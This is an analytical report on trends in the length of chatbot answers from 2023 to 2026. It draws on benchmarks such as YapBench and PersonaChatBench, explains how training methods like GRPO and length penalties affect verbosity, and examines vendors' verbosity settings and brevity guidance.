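Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built such a test, called YapBench. It has 304 prompts: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code or a single command, and 60 messages too vague to act on, such as "help" or a lone "42". For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient. The capital of Australia is among the questions, because assistants often add context to it. The score for one answer is its excess length in characters:

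excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups. The team ignored formatting symbols and any reasoning that the model produced separately from its answer. They used the models through an API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation).

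The 76 entries, some of them the same model with and without reasoning, cover models released up to the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest excess, 22.7 characters, or about four words. GPT-4 had 51.2 and GPT-5.2 had 86.8. The median entry had 274, and the wordiest, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had 1,427. The table shows OpenAI's main models in order of release:

| Model | Overall | Vague messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
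|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

OpenAI's models became much wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and have mostly become terser since. Most of the change in both directions comes from the coding prompts. GPT-4 Turbo typically added about 100 words of explanation to a one-line command, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave little more than the command. On factual questions, the models never added much more than a sentence of unnecessary text.

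Replies to vague messages became longer, but the minimal answer is a debatable standard for such messages. When the message was "42", GPT-5.2 mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and asked for context, which many people would prefer to a bare request for clarification. Gemini 3 Flash also covered molybdenum, baseball, Lewis Carroll and the character code for an asterisk. Without the vague messages, GPT-5.2 averages 35 excess characters, compared with 25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 55 for GPT-4 and 15 for GPT-5. OpenAI's recent models are therefore about as brief as its oldest ones on questions with a definite answer.

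Across the 57 models with known release dates, excess length rose slightly with date (r = 0.21). Borisov and colleagues take this as a sign that unwanted text tends to increase over time. But release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and by the ordinary test a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so the sample contains fewer than 57 independent observations. The list also has few early models, with no Claude model before 3.5 and no Gemini model before 2.0.

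### Compared with reference answers

Datasets of questions and answers provide another baseline for length, because people wrote most of the answers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of these answers with those of 12 models, using 1,024 questions from each of five datasets. The table gives the average answer length in tokens for four of the models, an older and a newer one from each of two developers.

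| Questions | Reference answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About tweets | 4 | 13 | 23 | 72 | 395 |
| About stories | 7 | 23 | 45 | 37 | 672 |
| Bing searches | 23 | 40 | 128 | 169 | 683 |
| Google searches | 27 | 63 | 142 | 219 | 535 |
| General instructions | 68 | 78 | 123 | 176 | 540 |

GPT-4o mini's answers were 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on every dataset. This agrees with the rise in YapBench between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the GPT-4o generation.

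The figures for open models such as Llama need more caution. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on the tweet questions, close to the 2,000-token limit, and much of what the Phi-3 models wrote was irrelevant to the question. These models are probably failing to stop rather than adding detail that a rater might like. The team also ran the open models with a setting that discourages repeated words, which may have made it harder for some of them to finish.

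Two of the researchers then marked up 500 responses by hand. On average, the minimal answer took up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21% and explanation 11.5%. Irrelevant text, pleasantries and repetition made up the remaining quarter. So most of the text beyond the minimal answer was material that only some readers would want. Additional information and explanation made up a larger share of the text from newer models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini.

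The models could have been briefer. Asking for only the minimal answer cut response length by up to 88%, and the answers then overlapped more with the reference answers. (An overlap score naturally favours answers about as short as the references, so this isn't strong evidence of better quality.)

### Following one product over time

Comparing a newer model with an older one mixes changes in style with changes in ability. Comparing successive versions of the same model comes closer to isolating style. Epoch AI, a research group, recorded the average number of output tokens models used on benchmark questions up to April 2025, including several versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmarks include MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

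| Version | Tokens, MATH level 5 | Accuracy | Tokens, GPQA Diamond | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 671 | 51% | 588 | 49% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 702 | 53% | 589 | 49% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 791 | 50% | 726 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 440 | 52% | 421 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 451 | 57% | 354 | 55% |

Between August and November 2024, GPT-4o's answers grew by 13% on one benchmark and 23% on the other without becoming more accurate. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more accurate, and its answers were about as long as before in mathematics and shorter in science. However, these benchmarks consist of exam questions, which are a narrow sample of what people ask, and extra working on a hard problem is not necessarily padding.

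*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 142,808 conversations that people shared through public links between April 2023 and October 2025. ChatGPT's replies in it averaged 1,230 tokens, compared with 348 in ShareGPT, an earlier collection of shared ChatGPT conversations.

The two collections are hard to compare because several things besides ChatGPT's style probably changed between them. Users may have moved to longer tasks, such as writing whole documents or programs. The newer collection also covers more languages, and 18% of its conversations are in Japanese, which the token counter used for these figures splits into more tokens than English. People also chose which conversations to share, and most likely picked ones in which the model produced something substantial. In WildChat, a large collection of conversations that users agreed to have logged in exchange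 for free access, replies averaged only 520 tokens.

The same caution applies to differences between products. Replies averaged 1,142 tokens for Grok, 803 for Gemini and 576 for Claude, but the Claude figure comes from only 946 conversations, and people brought different requests to each service.

### The models of late 2026

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It tests how well assistants serve different kinds of user. A language model plays the user, following a private description of a person's needs and habits, and the assistant has to discover those needs in conversation. In the trip-planning part of the benchmark, five OpenAI models had the shortest median first replies, at 43 to 57 words. The medians for the 13 models from other developers ranged from 69 to 178 words.

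Models with shorter first replies also tended to satisfy more of these simulated travelers. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was −0.82 between the length of the first reply and the pass rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant met every need marked as critical. The link is weaker than this figure suggests, because only 30% of conversations produced a clear pass or fail, and the mix of travelers in that 30% differed between models. Some travelers explicitly wanted concise replies. Among the "skeptical comparers", who made up more than half of the decided cases, the correlation was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. A broader score for how well the assistant met each need, critical or not, had no clear relation to length. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, both simulated the travelers and judged the conversations, and Deng and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured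 models from its own family.

The benchmark's financial questions show what a short reply can leave out. In one case, a simulated adviser who wanted answers of about 150 words asked how a dying client could divide shares and a property equally and tax-efficiently between two children.

- GPT-6 Sol opened with 246 words. When the adviser called this a bit long, it recommended in 106 words that the executor sell everything and split the money. The adviser was satisfied, but the answer earned 5 of 109 points for substance, partly because it never mentioned that the sale would trigger capital gains tax.
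- Claude Sonnet 5.5 opened with 904 words and followed with 395. It earned all 109 points, and the adviser complained that there was still too much detail to use quickly.

Deng and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a conflict, so it doesn't show how often short replies leave out something important. They found 196 similar pairs, in which GPT-6 Sol met the user's needs but fell short on substance while a competing model did the reverse. In another case, GPT-5.5 gave a would-be investor more than 1,600 words, then 750 after the user complained about the amount of detail. It still received 90% of the points for substance because the criteria for that grade didn't include the request for brevity.

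PersonaChatBench found that in late 2026 the usual length of a first reply differed by a factor of about four between leading models given the same opening message. It includes no models from 2023 or 2024, so it can't show whether replies have become shorter since then.

### One assistant, several lengths

An API test such as YapBench may not reflect the answers people see in an app, because the app adds its own system prompt and may use a different model version or different settings. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements and questions on sensitive subjects, such as religion, politics and hate speech, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They sent each one once through the API and once through the public website, in one week of October 2025.

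| Average reply (characters) | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2,333 | 1,746 |
| ChatGPT | 1,389 | 2,752 |

Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini's replies were 68% longer than ChatGPT's through the API, but ChatGPT's were 58% longer than Gemini's on the website. They infer that the companies configure the API and the website differently, though they could not see the settings. Sensitive subjects may exaggerate these differences, since some replies are refusals or carry long warnings.

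Speaking instead of typing can affect answer length even more. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026) gave four assistants a 120-word account from a distressed person who had been hurt in a fight, and collected 30 replies from each assistant under each condition.

| Median reply (words) | Audio API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 |
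| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 |

Gemini and Grok wrote about nine times as much in the text app as they spoke in the voice app, and GPT about the same. The API and the apps ran different models, which explains some of the variation between columns. (Claude's API doesn't accept audio, so it received a transcript with measurements of the recording.)

Brevity had a drawback here too. In the text apps, every reply told the person to get medical care. In the voice apps, 25 of 30 replies did so for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Among the voice replies, those that left out this advice were shorter. But length can't be the whole cause, because nine of GPT's voice replies left out the advice even though its voice and text replies were about equally long.

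A study that compares one year's API with another year's app could therefore find a large rise or fall in answer length even if the model had not changed. The average over all of a product's users can also shift if more of them start speaking to it instead of typing.

### Reasoning that users don't read

Since late 2024, many assistants have worked through a problem at length before answering. Apps usually hide this reasoning or show a summary, so it costs time and money but little reading. Counting it with the answer makes it look as if answers have exploded in length. Epoch AI's data for MATH level 5 include it:

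| Model | Released | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 349 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,300 | 83% |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 4,133 | 95% |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 3,219 | 98% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 259 | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | February 2025 | 823 | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | February 2025 | 13,667 | 91% |

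Epoch AI reported in June 2025 that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer over time, even from models without separate reasoning. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output almost 17 times as long. On hard problems, though, GPT-4.1's extra text came with far more correct solutions, so most of it was probably useful working.

Reasoning has become shorter in some newer models and longer in others. OpenAI's o3 used fewer tokens than o1 and solved more problems. In the summer of 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared successive models on easy knowledge questions, mathematics and logic puzzles. Newer closed models generally used fewer tokens than their predecessors, while newer versions of the open DeepSeek and Qwen models used more.

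The models spent hundreds of tokens on average even on questions that needed no reasoning, of which there were five, including one asking for the capital of Australia. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek's R1 generated reasoning about whether the question was for a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere, ending with a plan to keep the answer short. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. On a mathematics problem about apple trees, R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268.

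R1's hidden reasoning about Brazil ended in a two-word answer, so long reasoning doesn't have to produce a long reply. YapBench, which counts only the visible answer, supports this. Turning reasoning on slightly raised the excess of GPT-5.2, from 86.8 to 89.8 characters, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from 97.0 to 99.2. It halved the excess of DeepSeek V3.2, from 426 to 215, and tripled that of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, from 267 to 800.

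### Why reasoning grew without raters

Training can produce long reasoning even without raters who prefer thorough-looking answers. Developers train reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, and *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes the basic reward as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that tries several approaches and checks its work is right more often, so training makes long reasoning more common. Because the reward does not depend on length, it does not discourage further checks once they have become nearly useless.

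The training algorithm can add a bias of its own. In GRPO, the gap between an answer's reward and its group's average, called the advantage, decides whether training makes the answer more or less likely. In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so the push on each token is the advantage divided by the number of tokens:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
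|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.002 |
| Right, long | 5,000 | +1 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong, long | 5,000 | −1 | −0.0002 |

This favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. On problems the model usually gets wrong, training can therefore make its wrong answers longer, even though nobody prefers them that way. Olmo 3's developers avoided this by averaging over the whole batch.

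Developers can also charge for length directly, as they can in RLHF. The simplest version subtracts the charge from every answer's reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − λ × length

*Thinking Fast and Right* warns that a large λ can make a model collapse into short, wrong answers. With λ = 0.0002, for example, a correct solution of 6,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.2 and a wrong guess of 100 tokens gets −0.02, so training favours guessing.

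A safer version charges only for right answers:

reward = 1 − γ × length if right, 0 if wrong

As long as γ × length stays below 1, a right answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one. But *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance. GRPO's comparison of each reward with the average could cause this. Suppose γ = 0.0001 and all four answers to a problem are right, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.75. The two longer answers fall below the average, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. If the model needs such careful working on harder problems, it may become worse at solving them.

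Several teams have therefore made the length penalty conditional. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL penalizes length only in correct answers, and not at all when accuracy in the batch falls. ASRR starts to penalize length only after the model has reached a target accuracy, and DAPO penalizes only tokens beyond a set length.

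These methods depend on knowing whether an answer is right, which lets a developer see when shorter reasoning was enough. A preference-trained reward model cannot check an essay or a piece of advice in this way. Progress in shortening reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether developers have fixed length bias in ordinary answers.

### Padding as a sign of uncertainty

A model may also write more because it is unsure, as a student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question may write down everything related to it in the hope of including the right point. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) found something similar in language models and called it verbosity compensation. According to Borisov and colleagues' summary of the results, models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less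 accurate, and they had higher perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is about its next words.

Hard questions could produce both the uncertainty and the extra words, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. If uncertainty does cause padding, a length penalty can remove the list of possibilities without reducing the model's uncertainty, and the reader loses a clue that the model is uncertain. In the GRPO experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a strong penalty left a model less accurate and slightly more confident, which is compatible with this concern.

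Uncertainty about the facts can't explain most of the excess length in YapBench, because its factual questions are easy for nearly any chat model. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all named Jupiter immediately, then added its diameter and other facts. Uncertainty about what the user wants better explains the long replies to "42" and "help", because a model that can't tell what is being asked covers several possibilities.

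Borisov and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that long answers stem from learned preferences. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models arithmetic word problems whose answers were already stated in the text. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. When GPT-4 compared answers to these problems, it tended to prefer the long ones even when they were wrong and the short ones right.

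### A rise or a fall?

Averaging over all developers hides large changes in both directions. The table follows nine product lines through YapBench, with reasoning off where there was a choice:

| Product line | Excess characters, oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, main models | GPT-4 Turbo 253 → GPT-4o 167 → GPT-5 101 → GPT-5.2 87 |
| OpenAI, mini models | GPT-4o mini 183 → GPT-4.1 mini 76 → GPT-5 mini 251 |
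| Google, Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro 540 → Gemini 3 Pro 226 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash 327 → 2.5 Flash 211 → 3 Flash 339 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 200 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 285 |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku 401 → Claude Haiku 4.5 333 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 1,427 → GLM-4.6 931 → GLM-4.7 66 |
| DeepSeek | V3 346 → V3.2 426 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B 313 → Llama 4 Maverick 343 |

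Four of the nine lines ended lower than they started and five ended higher, although the rises for Google's Flash models and Meta's Llama are within the margin of error. OpenAI's main line fell by two thirds if the series starts with GPT-4 Turbo, but rose almost fourfold if it starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The measurements therefore do not show that visible answers have generally become shorter, or that they have generally become longer since 2024. The best-supported rise is from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o generation, because both YapBench and the comparison with reference answers show it. The clearest falls since then are limited to particular developers, and sometimes to a single release. Z.ai's models went from the wordiest in the test to the fourth most concise within 2025. That change is too large and sudden to reflect a gradual shift in what raters like.

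## How do developers set answer length in their products?

Developers can shorten a model's answers even if raters' preferences don't change. In early 2026, while preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found the model "quite verbose", which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company addressed this with training, instructions in the prompt, and a better display of the model's reasoning in the product. OpenAI offers developers a length setting in its API, and both companies publish guidance on how long answers should be.

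### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has covered length since its first version in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. Anyone applying this rule must still decide whether a user who asks for the capital of Australia needs only the word "Canberra" or a paragraph about the city. Such guidance could still affect training if raters follow it, as OpenAI's raters of book summaries apparently did when asked to judge how well each summary used its length.

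Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations covering 225 of its points, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. There were fewer than three conversations per point on average, so little can be learned about length from the totals. In one example, the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. This tests whether a model obeys an explicit limit, which is much easier to grade than whether an answer without a limit is too long.

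Anthropic gives developers separate advice for each model. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says the model fits the length of its answer to its estimate of the task's complexity, usually writing short answers for simple lookups and much longer ones for open-ended analysis. A model without length bias should behave roughly this way, though Anthropic gives no figures for how well Opus 4.8 does this.

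Some later models had different habits, which Anthropic describes in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and *Prompting best practices*. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Default behaviour | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Can elaborate beyond what the task needs, especially at higher effort | Add one short instruction to be brief |
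| Claude Opus 5 | Writes longer answers than earlier Opus models | Ask for conciseness, because lowering effort does not reliably shorten answers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Writes fewer progress updates during long tasks and uses less formatting | Ask for updates, and remove any instruction to keep them brief |

The general guide also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's main models in late 2026. It describes the company's latest models as less verbose than their predecessors, except for Opus 5. Anthropic's list of differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 does not include response length, so Opus 5.5 may also give longer answers.

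### Announcements of shorter answers

OpenAI has announced several times that a new model writes less, but has seldom given a measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* credits GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with "generally lower verbosity" than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but gives no figure and adds that developers still need to state their preference in the prompt. YapBench only partly supports the claim, since GPT-5.2 wrote less excess text than GPT-5 overall but more on factual questions. OpenAI next made such a claim about GPT-5.5, describing its default style in *Using GPT-5.5* as "more concise and direct", again without a figure.

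GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI called the original ChatGPT excessively verbose. The company promised answers that were "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines than GPT-5.3 Instant, but these figures compare a single pair of answers, to a user who wanted to tell a coworker to stop talking so much. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* repeated them as if they applied to the model in general.

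In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a new tea shop to try. The new model's answer has about 205 words, only a tenth fewer than the old model's roughly 230. OpenAI picked both examples, so neither gives a good estimate of the average change.

OpenAI concedes that the older answer about the coworker was more complete, particularly on what not to do, but considers it too elaborate for a casual question. That seems fair in this case. The developers of Olmo 3 described altering their preference data, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement what it changed to make answers shorter. It could have used new preference data, a different reward, a new system prompt in ChatGPT or some combination.

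OpenAI revised the model again before the end of June. According to the release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, the update brought "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The May version evidently still wrote more of these than OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that the next model family, GPT-5.6, tends to be more concise by default than GPT-5.5, again without giving a figure for answer length. Yet OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses" and often uses lists, tables and headings. Each announcement compares a model only with its recent predecessors, and a later release can reverse the change, so a series of such claims doesn't amount to a measured decline in answer length.

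Two other kinds of figure in these guides are easy to mistake for measurements of verbosity:

- OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results on several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. Output tokens include hidden reasoning, so this total can fall while the visible answers stay long.
- OpenAI reports a reduction of 41% to 66% in total tokens in some of its tests of coding agents. That came from giving the agents shorter system prompts, and the total includes the text that the model reads.

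### The verbosity parameter

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a `verbosity` parameter in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*. Developers can set it to low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI describes the setting as a hint to the model, so it doesn't guarantee a particular length. A cap on output tokens sets a hard limit, but it can cut an answer off in the middle instead of making it concise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* demonstrates the parameter on two requests to GPT-5 mini, with one answer at each setting. The table gives the output tokens:

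| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

From the low setting to the high one, the total token count roughly doubled for the poem and quadrupled for the program. The visible text probably grew by more. The shortest poem has about 190 words, or roughly 250 tokens, so more than half of its 560 tokens were probably hidden reasoning.

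OpenAI concludes from two requests, with one answer per setting, that the parameter reliably changes length and depth while preserving correctness. That is too little evidence to establish the claim, although the differences are large enough to suggest that the setting works. Some of the extra length came from added features rather than explanation. At the low setting, the model wrote a plain script that sorts the numbers and prints how long it took. At the high setting, it wrote a program with two sorting methods, command-line options and a check that the result was in order. A developer building a reusable tool might want all of that, but the request was only for a program that sorts an array.

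The same length setting can produce answers of different lengths on different models. OpenAI says that the low setting produces proportionally shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4, and recommends it as a starting point for developers who want concise answers. Anyone who compares two models' answer lengths through the API needs to report which setting each one used.

According to Anthropic, effort on Opus 5 controls how much the model reasons, not how long its answers are. OpenAI likewise advises developers to treat the length of the final answer separately from the quality of the reasoning. If the two are separate, developers can shorten answers without reducing the model's reasoning, but Anthropic's experience with its coding agent suggests that they are not always separate.

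### What brevity instructions ask for

Most of the companies' current advice on length is text for developers to paste into a system prompt. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests "Keep responses focused, brief, and concise", followed by requests to keep caveats short and to explain things in summary unless the user wants depth. It recommends adding a second reminder near the end of a long system prompt. Anthropic says a short instruction like this is effective but does not report how much it shortens answers.

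The suggested wording for Fable 5 includes this sentence: "Being readable and being concise are different things, and readability matters more." The model is told to save space by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and it must not compress its sentences into fragments, abbreviations and arrows. Anthropic had seen Fable 5 write this way after long tasks, using labels it had made up while working. Judged by word count alone, this style would look like an improvement, even though it is more work to read.

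OpenAI recommends telling GPT-5.6 what a short answer must keep. Its sample prompt lists required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, followed by the instruction "Trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance, and optional background first." For the question about jump-starting a car, this would keep the warning about sparks near the battery and drop a cheerful opening, a distinction that a plain length penalty can't make.

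In its sample prompt for GPT-6, OpenAI asks for "clear, concise paragraphs" and for lists only where they make the material easier to read. But it also asks for enough explanation and detail to be useful, so it is requesting a different style as much as a shorter answer.

### When an instruction to be brief did harm

The brevity instruction that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code set one limit for final responses and a tighter one for text between the agent's actions. Only final responses could exceed their limit if the task required more detail.

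Anthropic found the 3% drop in quality by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. The drop appeared on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because Anthropic reported the evaluation that exposed the problem, 3% may overstate the average loss across coding tasks. Still, Anthropic said the line had an "outsized" effect on the model's intelligence in Claude Code.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the instruction caused the drop. The text between actions may serve partly as working notes. For example, an agent that has just read an error message may write down what it thinks went wrong, and that note stays in the conversation for later steps. A 25-word limit would remove some of those notes. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more verbose than Opus 4.6, but the drop occurred on Opus 4.6 too, so the harm wasn't limited to the more verbose model.

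Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that could make the model less capable will also get a longer trial and a gradual release.

The same account describes a second reversal, which involved reasoning rather than visible text. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

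Brevity instructions can also go out of date. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-5.6 to check whether old lines such as "Be concise" are still useful, since they can now make answers too short. For the same reason, Anthropic advises removing such lines for Fable 5.1. Developers may keep an instruction written for a wordier model and then blame the new model when its answers leave things out.

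### Is an adjustable default a patch?

The verbosity parameter and the sample instructions let developers shorten a model's answers, but the models of 2023 and 2024 already wrote much shorter answers when researchers asked for brevity. To judge the effect of training, researchers have to look at what a model writes when nobody has mentioned length. If a developer must add an instruction to get suitably short answers, training has not removed the tendency to write long ones.

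A company may choose a detailed default deliberately, because no single length suits everyone, so the tendency doesn't necessarily come from length bias. A programmer may want only the command, while a customer with a billing problem may want to know why the charge appeared. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5's direct style can be too spare for customer-facing products, which may need more warmth and explanation. On this view, people changing the length setting doesn't show that the company got the default wrong.

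This is a good defence of adjustable length, but it fits OpenAI's parameter better than it fits Opus 5. In multi-turn safety tests, Anthropic found that model's responses "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable". Anthropic was describing a fault rather than presenting the length as a choice made for users' benefit, so the recommended instruction to be brief is at least partly a workaround.

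Differences in taste can't justify every long answer. Readers may reasonably disagree about how much detail an explanation of jump-starting a car needs, but hardly anyone who asks for the capital of Australia wants a paragraph about its parliament. A single application-wide setting has the same weakness as a plain length penalty, because turning it down may remove useful steps from the car explanation along with the paragraph about parliament. If a model matched the length of each answer to the question well, developers would need the setting mainly for questions on which readers differ.

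Most people also don't adjust the settings they have. After Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code to medium, it added notices and a selector to show users they could raise it, but most stayed on medium. Most of these users work with software. OpenAI's verbosity parameter is a setting for developers, so someone typing into ChatGPT gets the length OpenAI has chosen unless they ask for another. The default therefore determines how much most readers have to read. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default in May 2026, and the only figure it published for the change came from one question about a talkative coworker.
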